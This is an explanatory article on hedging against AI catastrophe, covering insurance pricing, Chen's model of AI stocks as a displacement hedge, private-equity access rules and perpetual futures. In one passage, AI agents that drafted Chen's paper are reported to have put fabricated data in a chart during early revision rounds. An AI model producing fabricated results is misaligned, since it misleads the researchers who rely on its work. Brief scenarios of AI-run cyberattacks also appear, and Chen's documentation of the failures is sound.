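# Financial hedges against AI catastrophe: restricted equity, missing markets, insurance, bonds and index contracts

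## What would it mean to hedge against an AI catastrophe?

A financial hedge is a holding that pays more when its owner is otherwise worse off. Fire insurance, for example, pays nothing in most years and a large sum if the house burns down. Wheat farmers hedge by selling part of a harvest in advance at a fixed price, since that contract gains value if the market price falls. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could also cause large losses, through lost wages, attacks on power grids or banks, or outcomes that nobody would survive, but few holdings would pay out if it did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance as a way to regulate AI developers, states that limits and exclusions in existing policies leave the economy "largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI".

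Whether a holding counts as a hedge depends on who owns it. Under the *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the American futures regulator, a bona fide hedge must reduce risks that a business faces. An office worker whose job AI might take over could hedge by buying shares in AI firms, but an AI firm's founder who bought the same shares would add to their existing exposure to the industry.

### What a hedge is worth

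Pricing starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1% yearly chance of losing $100 gives an expected loss of $1 a year, or 1% of the sum covered. For natural disasters, specialist firms use models to estimate both the probability that a disaster will meet the conditions for a payout and the loss that investors should expect, according to Wharton's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021). AI has no stable record of past damage on which to base such a model. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons why insurers will not cover extreme cases. The other is that losses from a single event could exceed any one insurer's capital.

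Buyers will often pay more than the expected loss, because a dollar matters more to them when they are poor. Cochrane (2005), in a survey of finance and macroeconomics, describes the extra return on risky assets as compensation for their tendency to pay off badly in "bad times". A hedge does the reverse, so people accept a low or even negative average return on it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013) gives the general rule. The price of an asset is a sum over all possible states of the world:

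P = Σ π(s) · m(s) · x(s)

Here π(s) is the probability of state s, x(s) is the asset's payout in that state, and m(s) is a weight for the value of money there. The weights are the same for every asset. An asset that pays mainly in states where m is high is expensive relative to its average payout.

Suppose, for example, that a household has constant relative risk aversion of 4. Constant relative risk aversion is a standard assumption that a household dislikes a gamble over a given percentage of its consumption equally whether it is rich or poor, and the number measures how strongly. If normal consumption is 1, an extra dollar is worth c⁻⁴ times its normal value when consumption is c. When consumption falls by 25%, to 0.75, an extra dollar is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times its normal value. Suppose this fall has a 1% chance of happening. A contract that pays $100 if it happens has an expected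 payout of $1, but the household would pay a little over $3 for it today, ignoring interest and ordinary growth.

The multiple of three applies only to a small amount of cover, because each dollar received makes the bad state less bad and so lowers the value of the next dollar. To insure the whole loss, the household would pay about 0.45% of its consumption against an expected payout of 0.25%, so the multiple for full cover is closer to 1.8. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. With risk aversion of 2, the household would value a small amount of cover at 1.8 times the expected payout. With risk aversion of 4 and a fall of one half, it would value the same cover at 16 times the expected payout.

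Sellers may charge more for a hedge than the household is willing to pay. AI Frontiers guesses that a bond covering AI developers would have an expected loss of 2% a year and cost 10% to 14% a year, five to seven times the expected loss. Developers might pay that much, but the household in the example would not.

### Complete and incomplete markets

Economists call a market complete when it has at least as many independent assets as there are states of the world. A person can then combine assets so that they receive money in one chosen state and no other. Suppose that next year can turn out in three ways: no AI shock, a wave of job losses, or an attack that shuts down the power grid. A bank deposit pays the same in all three. A broad share index and an index of AI shares might each pay differently across them. As long as none of the three assets duplicates a mix of the other two, a household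 can combine them to get whatever cover it wants. Without the AI index, the market is incomplete, meaning that people cannot trade some risks because no available asset pays out on them.

A hedge also carries counterparty risk, since whoever owes the money may be unable or unwilling to pay. Governments that buy disaster cover worry about this. According to the World Bank's *IDA Financial Products*, when the Bank arranges such cover with private firms, it offers its clients protection against the failure of the private party.

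Basis risk is the risk that a hedge pays too little, or nothing, because its payout depends on a proxy for the owner's loss. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Glossary of Terms* gives the example of crop insurance that pays according to rainfall, where the parties may disagree over whether it covers crop disease caused by drought. The payout can also exceed the loss. The search for a usable proxy for AI losses has made little progress. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which compares ways of covering a failure at one widely used AI provider, warns that a service outage or a return to an earlier version of a model may not closely match the insured losses.

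### Three outcomes under one word

People use "catastrophe" for at least three different outcomes of advanced AI, and a hedge that makes sense for one can be useless for another.

In a **displacement** catastrophe, AI works and output grows, but the typical household ends up with less because AI and its owners take over income that the household used to earn. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, calls a sudden version of this a negative AI singularity in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). AI agents wrote most of the paper to his specification. In its baseline case, total consumption rises by 50% while the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it did before. This is the 25% fall in the example above. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

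The losers here are mainly people who live on wages, and the money to compensate them exists. Suppose households begin with 70 of every 100 units of consumption, as in Chen's later examples. The shock reduces their consumption to 52.5 and raises that of the owners of AI from 30 to 97.5, so the owners gain almost four times what the households lose. If the owners also have risk aversion of 4, a unit of money after the shock is worth less than a hundredth of its normal value to them and 3.2 times its normal value to the households. Both sides would therefore gladly trade in advance at a very wide range of prices. Chen argues that they cannot, because much of the relevant ownership is closed to the public, and that households bid up listed AI shares as a partial substitute. Money would remain fully useful, because shops and courts would be open and there would be more goods to buy than before.

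In a **bounded disaster**, AI causes destruction, but courts, banks and markets survive it. AI Frontiers gives as examples an AI-run cyberattack that badly damages the power grid and a breach that ends in stolen data and ransomware. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* cites Axios reporting that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are privately planning for the political response to a cyberattack on finance, internet access, electricity or water, and that several insiders expect a major incident within six to twelve months. OpenAI says it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

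It is disputed how large the damage might be. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet and causes "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". It also reports that Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched". The article gives no calculation for either view, so the figure is better read as a scenario than as an estimate.

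The losses would fall on the firms and households that the attack hits, and on the AI developer if a court holds it liable. The possible payers are the developer, insurers, their reinsurers, investors in catastrophe bonds (who earn a high coupon but lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster occurs), and ultimately the state. The private payers may not have enough money. Anthropic warns in the registration statement for its planned stock-market listing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors' allocations to catastrophe bonds and similar securities reached a record $136 billion in 2025, according to figures from the broker Aon in Investor.bg's *Как хедж фондовете прекрояват 180-годишен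 застрахователен модел*, a Bulgarian account of Bloomberg reporting. That whole pool, which mostly backs cover for natural disasters, is smaller than the damage Amodei describes.

Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, finds that insurance policies could cover operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, but that failures affecting many organisations at once are much harder to insure, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

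After a bounded disaster, people urgently need money to repair equipment and replace lost income. But a firm that waits until the danger is obvious to buy protection may find that nobody is selling it. The market for terrorism insurance collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the collapse froze large construction projects and grounded commercial flights until governments intervened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance system, cites this as a precedent for AI.

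Nobody can collect on a hedge after extinction or collapse. After extinction, no one is left to pay or be paid. Some people survive a collapse, but without working courts, banks or property registers they cannot enforce a claim on an insurer, and cash may buy very little. Everybody loses, so there is no unharmed group with funds to pay the rest. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* calls dangers at this extreme "intrinsically unhedgeable".

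The formula from the household example gives a misleading answer for extinction. As consumption approaches zero, c⁻⁴ grows without limit, which implies that people should pay any price for cover. But the formula assumes that a payout can buy food, shelter and other consumption, and after extinction it can't. Chen sets both consumption and the payoff on every asset to zero in extinction, but concedes in the paper's preface that it would be cleaner to treat consumption there as undefined.

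These outcomes are not sharply separated. An attack that cuts electricity for a week is a bounded disaster, but a year-long outage across a continent might not be. The same burst of AI progress could both displace workers and make attacks easier. Anyone who drafts a contract has to decide which of these events it covers and be fairly confident that the payer will still be solvent after the event.

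### Moving a loss and making it less likely

A hedge does not change the probability of the bad event. The *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, from the United Nations disaster agency UNDRR, defines risk transfer as shifting "the financial consequences of particular risks from one party to another". Risk reduction makes the event less likely or less damaging. A homeowner transfers fire risk by buying insurance and reduces it by installing a sprinkler.

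In the household example, suppose an insurer offers full cover for a premium equal to the expected loss, 0.25% of consumption. Accepting the offer would be worth about 0.2% of consumption to the household. Removing the danger altogether, at no cost to the household, would be worth about 0.45%. The difference is the expected loss, which the household still pays for through its premium and which no contract can eliminate.

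How much a hedge can help depends on the outcome. If AI displaces workers, society has more to consume in total, so a transfer from winners to losers could in principle fully cover a household's loss. A bounded disaster leaves society with less, and a transfer can at best spread the damage over people who can bear it. Only prevention has any value against extinction.

Some proposed contracts are meant to do both jobs. Under the bond that AI Frontiers proposes, each developer would pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on an independent index of its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. The proposal claims that this incentive would also lower the risk of extinction, even though the bond could never pay out on it. That is possible, but the sums look too small to support the claim. The proposal assumes a premium of about $10 million a year for each large developer,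 and notes that such companies already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. A surcharge on a premium of that size would give them little reason to change their practices, unless regulators required far more cover.

Insurers can influence safety before any loss occurs, since many simulate an AI system's errors before agreeing to a policy. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls the result "a de facto audit". Cover can also reduce safety through moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when someone else bears the loss. A developer that has passed its worst losses on to investors has less to fear from them. AI Frontiers accepts that bonds that pay on industry-wide losses have a version of this problem, because one careless company's costs would fall partly on its competitors. The problem hardly arises when a household buys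 cover against displacement, because no single household can hasten or delay the event.

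## Why might AI shares protect a household against displacement?

If AI moves income from workers to the owners of AI, a worwho owns AI shares gets some of it back. Chen first applied this idea to his own job. He expected large AI disruptions to benefit technology shares, so owning them would partly offset any damage to his earning power. His paper *Hedging the Singularity*, dated April 2026 and revised in July, calculates how much investors who reason this way would raise the price of AI shares.

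### How the model works

The model has two groups, a household that represents ordinary investors and the AI owners. The household's willingness to pay sets the price of every listed share. The owners hold private stakes, such as founders' shares, that the household cannot buy. They also own some listed shares but do not affect their prices. The household begins with a fraction α of total consumption, and the owners consume the rest.

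Total consumption grows by 2% in an ordinary year, and a singularity occurs each year with probability p. If people survive it, total consumption jumps by a factor of 1 + η, but the household keeps only a fraction φ of its former share. Chen sets both η and φ to one half, which produces the 25% fall in the household's consumption described earlier. A later singularity can reduce the household's share again. A singularity kills everyone with probability ξ, and all payouts then stop.

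The household can buy AI stocks and other stocks. At the start, AI stocks pay out 15% of total consumption as dividends and other stocks pay out the remaining 85%. A singularity moves a fifth of the other stocks' portion to AI stocks, which raises the AI portion to 32%. Total consumption also grows by half, so AI dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other dividends rise by only 20%.

A share is worth whatever next year's dividend and next year's price are worth to the household today. From this Chen derives the price-dividend ratio, which is a share's price divided by its yearly dividend:

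P/D = A / (1 − A)

A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × (φ(1 + η))^(−γ) × Γ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| β | Weight on well-being next year relative to this year | 0.96 |
| g | Growth of consumption and dividends in an ordinary year | 0.02 |
| γ | Constant relative risk aversion | 4 |
| p | Yearly probability of a singularity | 0.01 |
| ξ | Probability that a singularity causes extinction | 0 |
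| φ | Fraction of its consumption share that the household keeps | 0.5 |
| η | Jump in total consumption | 0.5 |
| Γ | Factor by which a singularity multiplies dividends | 3.2 for AI stocks, 1.2 for others |

A is today's value of next year's dividend per dollar of this year's dividend. The dividend after that is worth A², the next A³, and so on, and the series adds up to A / (1 − A). The first term in the square brackets covers years without a singularity, the second covers a singularity that people survive, and extinction adds nothing. The second term multiplies the probability of a singularity that people survive by the value of a dollar to the poorer household and by the growth of the dividend.

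### The baseline result

If singularities were impossible, A would be about 0.905 and every share would trade at 9.5 times its dividend. Now suppose p is 1% and ξ is zero. After a singularity, a dollar is worth 3.16 times its normal value to the household, as in the earlier insurance example. An ordinary stock's dividend is also 1.2 times as large, so the second term is 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2, or 0.038. That raises A to 0.930 and the price-dividend ratio to 13.3.

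For AI stocks, the second term is 0.01 × 3.16 × 3.2, or 0.101. The value of A is 0.987, and the ratio is about 76, but the table in Chen's paper gives a ratio of 26.5.

The two figures differ because the formula is exact for other stocks but only approximate for AI stocks. It treats the price-dividend ratio of AI stocks as the same before and after a singularity, which amounts to assuming that every singularity multiplies their portion of dividends by 2.13, as the first does. Their portion would then go from 15% to 32%, 68% and an impossible 146%. Under the model's rule, it goes from 15% to 32%, 46% and 56%, because other stocks have less left to lose each time. The error has a large effect on the price because A is close to 1. The correct ratio of 26.5 corresponds to an A of 0.964, and raising A to 0.987 nearly triples the price.

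Chen states that the formula is an approximation and computes the table by working backwards from a distant future in which AI stocks pay nearly all dividends. A quick check starts with the market as a whole. All stocks together pay out total consumption, which grows by the same factor in every singularity, so the formula is exact for the whole market and values it at 15.25 times dividends. Other stocks supply 85% of dividends and trade at 13.26 times their dividend. AI stocks make up the rest of the market's value, so they trade at (15.25 − 0.85 × 13.26) / 0.15, or 26.5, times their dividend.

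Readers have more reason than usual to make such checks, because AI agents wrote almost everything after the preface. Chen picked the best of several drafts they wrote from his specification, then had them revise it repeatedly against 25 automated tests. He stopped after 36 rounds, with two minor tests still failing, and then corrected two sentences by hand. He also wrote most of an appendix that records what went wrong. In the early rounds, for instance, the opening chart contained fabricated data, and the agents had left out the condition under which the price formula has a finite answer.

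Chen calls the result "good enough for me to put my name on it, but not much more". He complains that the literature review missed important papers and that the AI's economic reasoning is still below that of a good doctoral student. His specification also told the agents what to argue, including that AI stocks may be expensive because they work as a hedge. The agents therefore developed Chen's idea rather than arriving at it independently. The paper's baseline arithmetic is correct.

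### How much of the premium comes from displacement?

At the baseline, AI stocks cost twice as much per dollar of dividend as other stocks. Some of that would exist even if nobody needed a hedge, because AI dividends have a chance of tripling and buyers will pay for growth. Changing φ separates the two effects:

| Fraction of its share that the household keeps (φ) | Its consumption after a singularity | AI stocks | Other stocks | Ratio |
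|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25% lower | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 2/3 | unchanged | 11.8 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 50% higher | 9.1 | 8.8 | 1.04 |

The last row is Chen's complete-markets case, in which the household can buy the owners' private stakes and so keeps its original share of a larger economy. A dollar is then worth only a fifth of its normal value after a singularity, because the household is richer. AI dividends still become 3.2 times as large, but the household has much less use for them and the premium almost disappears. Both ratios are even slightly below the 9.5 that shares would fetch if singularities were impossible. In this case, a rise in p would make AI stocks cheaper. (The approximate formula works well here, since the exact figure for AI stocks is also 9.1.)

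In the middle row the household neither gains nor loses, so the 20% premium reflects growth alone. Most of the baseline premium therefore comes from the household's fear of being poorer, as Chen claims, but only at his chosen values. The model also leaves out that investors will pay more for the shares if they expect AI firms to grow quickly without any singularity.

### Extinction risk

Chen's Proposition 2 is that a greater risk of extinction narrows the gap between the two kinds of stock. The factor 1 − ξ in the formula shrinks the value of payouts after a singularity, and AI stocks get more of their value from those payouts. Some of the results in the paper's table are:

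| Yearly chance of a singularity (p) | Chance that it causes extinction (ξ) | AI stocks | Other stocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 5% | 24.8 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

When p is 1%, raising ξ from zero to 20% lowers the price of AI stocks by 23% and the price of other stocks by about 10%. AI stocks still carry a premium because the household benefits from the hedge in the other 80% of singularities.

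This makes it hard to judge the danger of AI from share prices. An investor who becomes more worried about extinction should pay less for AI stocks, while one who becomes more worried about losing their job should pay more. If both worries grow together, the price might hardly move.

### A high price does not mean that households are protected

In Chen's model, households do not escape any of the damage by buying AI stocks. Chen fixes φ in advance, and the household's share of consumption already includes the returns on any stocks it owns. Its consumption therefore falls by 25% after a singularity, however much AI stocks cost. Their price rises until the household no longer wants to buy more.

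Suppose a household in the model buys this protection by selling $100 of other stocks and buying $100 of AI stocks. In an ordinary year AI stocks return 5.8% and other stocks 9.7%, so the switch costs the household $3.84. In the year of a singularity AI stocks return 152% and other stocks 32%, so the switch leaves the household $120 better off. The expected payout is about $1.20 a year and the expected cost is about $3.80, or 3.2 times as much. A dollar after the singularity is also worth 3.2 times as much to this household as a dollar in an ordinary year, so the household has no reason to make the switch.

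A household whose consumption would fall by half might have good reason to buy AI stocks. Its multiple is 16, as before, so the stocks would be cheap cover at 3.2 times the expected payout. A household with a secure job should sell AI stocks to people who need them more. Listed shares can therefore spread the risk among households, but households as a group can reduce their loss only if someone else takes on part of it.

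The AI owners are the obvious candidates to sell the household insurance, since a singularity makes them much richer, but Chen assumes that they stay out of the market. This assumption matters more than it first appears. Leaving extinction aside, only two things can happen each year, and the two kinds of stock pay off differently in each. The household's market is therefore already complete by the usual definition, provided that the household can sell borrowed shares. It still lacks a seller, but if the AI owners sold it some of their listed shares, it could insure itself without owning a private stake.

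A household would also need a large holding of AI stocks to protect itself. One that spends $50,000 a year and permanently loses a quarter of it has to replace $12,500 a year. At the model's prices, a singularity raises the yearly dividend on $100 of AI stocks by about $8.30. To cover the loss from those extra dividends, the household would need about $150,000 of AI stocks on top of the savings it already lives on. People who depend most on their wages are unlikely to have this much to invest.

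### The cost if no singularity comes

If the chance of a singularity is 1% a year, there is an 82% chance that none occurs in twenty years. In that case, at the model's rates of return and with dividends reinvested, $10,000 would grow to about $31,000 in AI stocks and about $64,000 in other stocks, so the hedged household would end up with about half as much.

The hedge could also lose money suddenly. If investors lowered their estimate of p from 1% to 0.1%, AI stocks would fall from 26.5 to 10.4 times their dividend, a drop of 61%, against 26% for other stocks. If the risk itself had fallen, this would be partly good news for a worker, whose job would be safer. But if investors had overestimated p and were correcting their mistake, a household that bought at 26.5 times the dividend would have paid far too much for its cover, and its job security would be no better than before.

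### Do actual share prices contain this premium?

Chen's own evidence is thin. He observes that the NASDAQ Composite, an American share index with many technology firms, has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. He calls this consistent with the model, in which AI stocks have a price-dividend ratio 1.3 to 2 times that of other stocks when p is between 0.5% and 1%. But he also notes that the NASDAQ contains much besides AI, that the S&P 500 contains a good deal of AI, and that faster earnings growth explains part of the difference. One index can also rise 50% more than another without becoming more expensive relative to its dividends.

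The model's absolute numbers are a poor guide to real markets. With the baseline values, a risk-free investment would pay about 10% a year after inflation, far more than government bonds do. The results also depend heavily on p, which nobody can observe. Doubling p from 1% to 2% raises the price-dividend ratio to 113 for AI stocks and 21 for other stocks, so AI stocks would cost more than five times as much per dollar of dividend. Some value of p will match almost any premium in the market, so a match is weak evidence for the model.

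Returns are a better test, because an expensive hedge should earn less than other shares as long as the bad event doesn't happen. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found the opposite in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. They measured weekly growth in AI use from January 2024 to April 2026 with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. They sorted listed firms into five groups by how closely their share prices moved with that growth. The most exposed group earned 0.604% a week more than the least exposed, which is over 30% a year.

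Taken at face value, this suggests that investors demand higher returns for holding AI-exposed shares, whereas in Chen's model they accept lower ones. Earlier work that Borri and colleagues discuss found the lower returns that Chen would expect for other kinds of technology, partly because innovators and other households share so little of each other's risk. But the period Borri and colleagues study is short, and they accept another explanation, that investors kept revising their view of which firms AI would help. A rising p would have much the same effect. If p rose from 0.1% to 1%, AI stocks in Chen's model would gain about 155% and other stocks about 36% as prices adjusted, after which AI stocks would earn less than others. A few years of high returns can therefore reflect AI shares becoming a more expensive hedge.

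One result in the study does help Chen's case. When leading AI companies released new models, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. A hedge against AI progress has to gain value when AI progresses, and these shares did. However, they were not necessarily what people think of as AI stocks. Exposure was highest in retail and lowest in health and non-durable goods, and the return gap remained after controlling for chipmakers' performance.

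Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025 by type of harm, and estimated how each American share reacted to unexpected changes in the coverage. If investors were paying for protection against displacement, shares that did well on news of it should have had lower returns afterwards. Shen found no reliable link between returns and exposure to news of socioeconomic harm, the category that includes job losses. The test is imprecise, because the category also covers inequality, energy demand and environmental damage, which could push a given share in different directions. Still, the result does not support the idea that share prices already reflect fear of displacement.

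This may be because the premium depends on how AI would affect the people who set share prices, and they may not resemble a typical household. Large funds and rich investors own many shares and have relatively little of their wealth at risk in the labour market. If AI would leave them no poorer, their position is closer to the lower rows of the φ table, where most of the premium is gone. Ordinary workers could then buy the hedge for less than Chen's baseline implies, since the people setting the price would not be competing with them for it.

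### When AI shares could fail as a hedge

Chen's household faces only one kind of bad event, and AI firms prosper in every version that the household survives. Workers could also lose income in events that hurt AI firms. A serious accident could lead to lawsuits or a government order to shut systems down, and AI shares would fall just as firms that depend on those systems were laying people off. Borri and colleagues cite research showing that firms that invest more in AI have higher market betas, meaning their shares tend to fall further when the whole market falls. In an ordinary recession, a worker who had moved their savings into AI shares might lose their job and also lose more of their savings than if they had left them where they were.

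Policy is also a source of risk. Shen found only one type of news coverage reliably linked to returns. It is labelled "misinformation", but its peaks mostly coincide with news about AI law, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen reads a rise in this coverage as a sign that policy is becoming clearer. On that reading, the shares most sensitive to the coverage give less protection when policy is uncertain, and investors have earned about an extra half a percent a month for holding them. The companies behind these shares tend to invest heavily. A disaster would probably make AI policy very uncertain, though Shen's results do not show how AI shares would behave after one.

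A household could also be right about displacement and pick the wrong firms. Educating Silicon's *Investing for the Singularity*, a blog post from November 2024, considers how to invest for AI far more capable than people, assuming that property rights survive. Its author thinks that a lead of a few months might let one company take most of the gains, and that a government might nationalise the winner. The post also suggests that Nvidia, the chip designer, could become worthless because it designs chips without making them and AI could do the designing. This is one investor's speculation, and the post advises diversifying broadly. But it shows how much Chen assumes when he has the listed AI sector double its portion of dividends.

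The premium depends on how much of other stocks' dividends a singularity would move to AI stocks. If it moved a tenth instead of a fifth, AI stocks would trade at 1.5 times the valuation ratio of other stocks instead of twice. If it moved none, both would trade at the same ratio, and AI shares would protect the household no better than any others. That could happen even in a singularity that made the owners of AI enormously rich, if the public had never been able to buy the winning company's shares. *Investing for the Singularity* considers a winner with no link to public markets fairly unlikely, because building such a system would take so much capital, but adds that if it did happen, it "might be the only thing that matters".

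## Why has so much AI equity been closed to ordinary investors?

At the start of 2026, ordinary savers could not buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, three of the leading American AI developers. They could buy shares in Google and Meta, but those companies earned most of their income from advertising. The three developers raised money in private deals with funds, large companies and rich individuals, and American law barred nearly everyone else from these deals. xAI reached the stock market in June, as part of its owner SpaceX, and Anthropic followed in November.

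### The rules on private shares

A company that sells shares in the United States must either register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or use an exemption. To register, it must publish a prospectus with audited accounts and a long list of risks. Many exemptions exclude or limit buyers who are not "accredited investors", according to the SEC. Start-ups most often use Rule 506(b), which lets a company raise any amount without a prospectus if it does not advertise. The company can sell to any number of accredited investors but to at most 35 other people, who must understand finance and receive extra disclosures. Most companies sell only to accredited investors to avoid these extra requirements.

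Under the rules set out in the SEC's *Accredited Investors*, a person qualifies in one of three ways:

- They earned more than $200,000 in each of the last two years, or $300,000 together with a spouse or partner, and expect to do so again.
- They have a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home.
- They hold one of three professional licences for selling securities or giving investment advice.

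The SEC reasons that such people can "fend for themselves" or survive a loss, and so do not need the protection of a registered sale. The concern is real, since a company in an exempt sale does not have to make the usual disclosures and its investors can lose everything. But wealth is a crude measure of financial knowledge, and the test does not measure what a person stands to lose from AI. The household in the last section that spends $50,000 a year and needs about $150,000 of AI stocks to protect itself would probably fail on both income and wealth.

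The SEC estimated that 13% of the population qualified after it last widened the definition, according to JD Supra. It also estimated that exempt sales raised $2.7 trillion in 2019, compared with $1.2 trillion from public sales. The exempt total includes bonds and investment funds as well as start-up shares, so it overstates the start-up investment closed to the other 87%. Still, companies could raise very large sums without selling to those people.

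Another rule limits how many shareholders a private company can have before it must publish regular accounts. A company with more than $10 million in assets must do so if one class of its shares has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors. Employees who received their shares as pay do not count. If a company of that size sold $1,000 of shares to each of 500 ordinary investors, it would raise only $500,000 and would then have to report to the public much as a listed company does.

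Private companies also restrict the sale of their shares. An employee or early investor who wants to sell usually needs the company's consent, and the company often has the right to buy the shares first at the price an outsider has offered. So even an accredited investor who finds a willing seller may be unable to buy.

### Why AI firms stayed private

AI developers were legally free to go public but had reasons to wait. They could raise enough money privately, and staying private kept their finances secret. Anthropic's listing documents showed an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and commitments to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to The Tech Portal. Competitors, suppliers and customers can now read those figures.

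Price also affects when a company lists. In June, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that OpenAI was considering delaying its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, until 2027 because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. By September, Altman was saying that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since said that it will list "when we feel is the right time for us" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*).

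### Ways round the restrictions

Investors who could not buy private AI shares have bought other things whose value depends on them. These products differ in what the buyer actually owns:

| Product | What the buyer owns | Who can usually buy it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company with a stake in an AI firm | A share of the listed company | Anyone with a brokerage account | The stake is a small part of the company |
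| Listed fund that holds private shares | A share of the fund | Anyone with a brokerage account | The fund's price can be far above the value of its holdings |
| Special purpose vehicle | Part of a company that exists to hold the shares | Accredited investors | Several layers of fees, and the AI firm may reject the transfer |
| Tokenised claim | A claim on whoever issued the token | Depends on the country | No shareholder rights, and the issuer may fail |
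| Perpetual future on an unlisted firm | A contract on the price | Customers of crypto exchanges outside the US | The exchange can close the position after a fall |

Amazon and Google each owned Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, according to The Tech Portal. Anyone with Amazon shares already indirectly owned a little of Anthropic, along with Amazon's warehouses, online shops and data centres. Shares in the Japanese investment group SoftBank give similar exposure to OpenAI. Dina reported that SoftBank's share price fell on news that OpenAI might delay its listing.

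Funds offer a purer holding but can be very expensive. Destiny Tech100, a fund with stakes in private technology companies, listed in New York in March 2024. It is a closed-end fund, which does not create new shares whenever people want to invest, so heavy demand pushes up the price of existing shares. Within weeks its shares traded at about $100, when the fund's holdings were worth about $5 a share. Even if the holdings had then risen tenfold in value, they would have been worth only half of what the buyer paid.

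A special purpose vehicle is a company that buys a block of private shares and sells interests in itself. It usually counts as a single holder of record, which helps the AI firm stay below the limit. The investor depends on the manager to keep the shares and pass on the proceeds, and sometimes one vehicle owns part of another. If there are two layers, each taking 5% of the money at the start and 20% of the profit at the end, and the shares triple, a $10,000 investment grows to about $20,800 instead of $30,000. The investment could also be worth nothing if the AI firm does not recognise the sale. OpenAI warned investors in August 2025 that it would not recognise shares sold without its consent.

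Tokenised claims put a similar arrangement on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger of the kind used for cryptocurrency. In 2025 the broker Robinhood offered "OpenAI tokens" to customers in Europe. OpenAI replied that the tokens were not OpenAI equity and that it had not approved any transfer of shares. Robinhood said its own interest in a special purpose vehicle backed the tokens. Customers therefore had a claim on Robinhood, which owned part of a vehicle that held the investment in OpenAI. A failure at Robinhood or the vehicle could have cost customers money even if OpenAI prospered.

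### Perpetual futures on unlisted firms

In a perpetual future, two traders take opposite sides on a price and no share changes hands. An ordinary futures contract ends on a fixed date, when its price has to match that of the underlying asset. A perpetual future never ends, so the exchange uses regular payments between the traders to keep the contract's price close to a reference price. If the contract trades above the reference price, buyers pay sellers every few hours, which discourages buying. If it trades below, sellers pay buyers.

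The reference price for a listed company is its stock exchange price. A private company has none, so the crypto exchange has to construct one, for example from private deals or an average of the contract's own recent prices. Traders are mostly betting on what the shares will fetch when they list. Trading in these contracts rose from $2 million in March 2026 to more than $12 billion in June, when SpaceX listed, according to data from the analytics firm CryptoQuant in *CME Group Lawsuit Throws Spanner in Works for US-Based Crypto Perps Business*. The June figure was 55% of all trading in share-based perpetuals on crypto exchanges. American customers could not trade these contracts.

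Just before Anthropic's listing, contracts on the company traded at about $110.50, 0.9% below the opening price of $111.50, although Anthropic had sold its shares the night before at $83. Informal quotes reported by The Tech Portal that morning pointed to an opening between $100 and $107. But this was an easy test, because traders could already see signs of strong demand. By the end of the day the shares had fallen to $97.17, well below the price the contracts had implied. The result also gives little evidence of how closely such a contract would track a company that stays private for years, as a hedge would need to.

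### Perpetual futures on listed shares

American exchanges can now offer perpetual futures on individual listed companies, though they may not be able to for long. Kalshi, Coinbase Derivatives and Bitnomial applied on 18 September 2026, according to Protos' *Kalshi, Coinbase stock perps under threat ahead of CFTC deadline* (2026). The CFTC, the futures regulator, did not object within the 45 days allowed. Gesmer Updegrove's *Stock Perpetual Futures Are Here* (2026) reports that the law therefore treated the applications as approved on 3 November, and that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, announced that trading could begin. Selig said that the CFTC and the SEC would both oversee the contracts, The Block reported. Kalshi soon offered contracts on more than 50 companies, including SpaceX.

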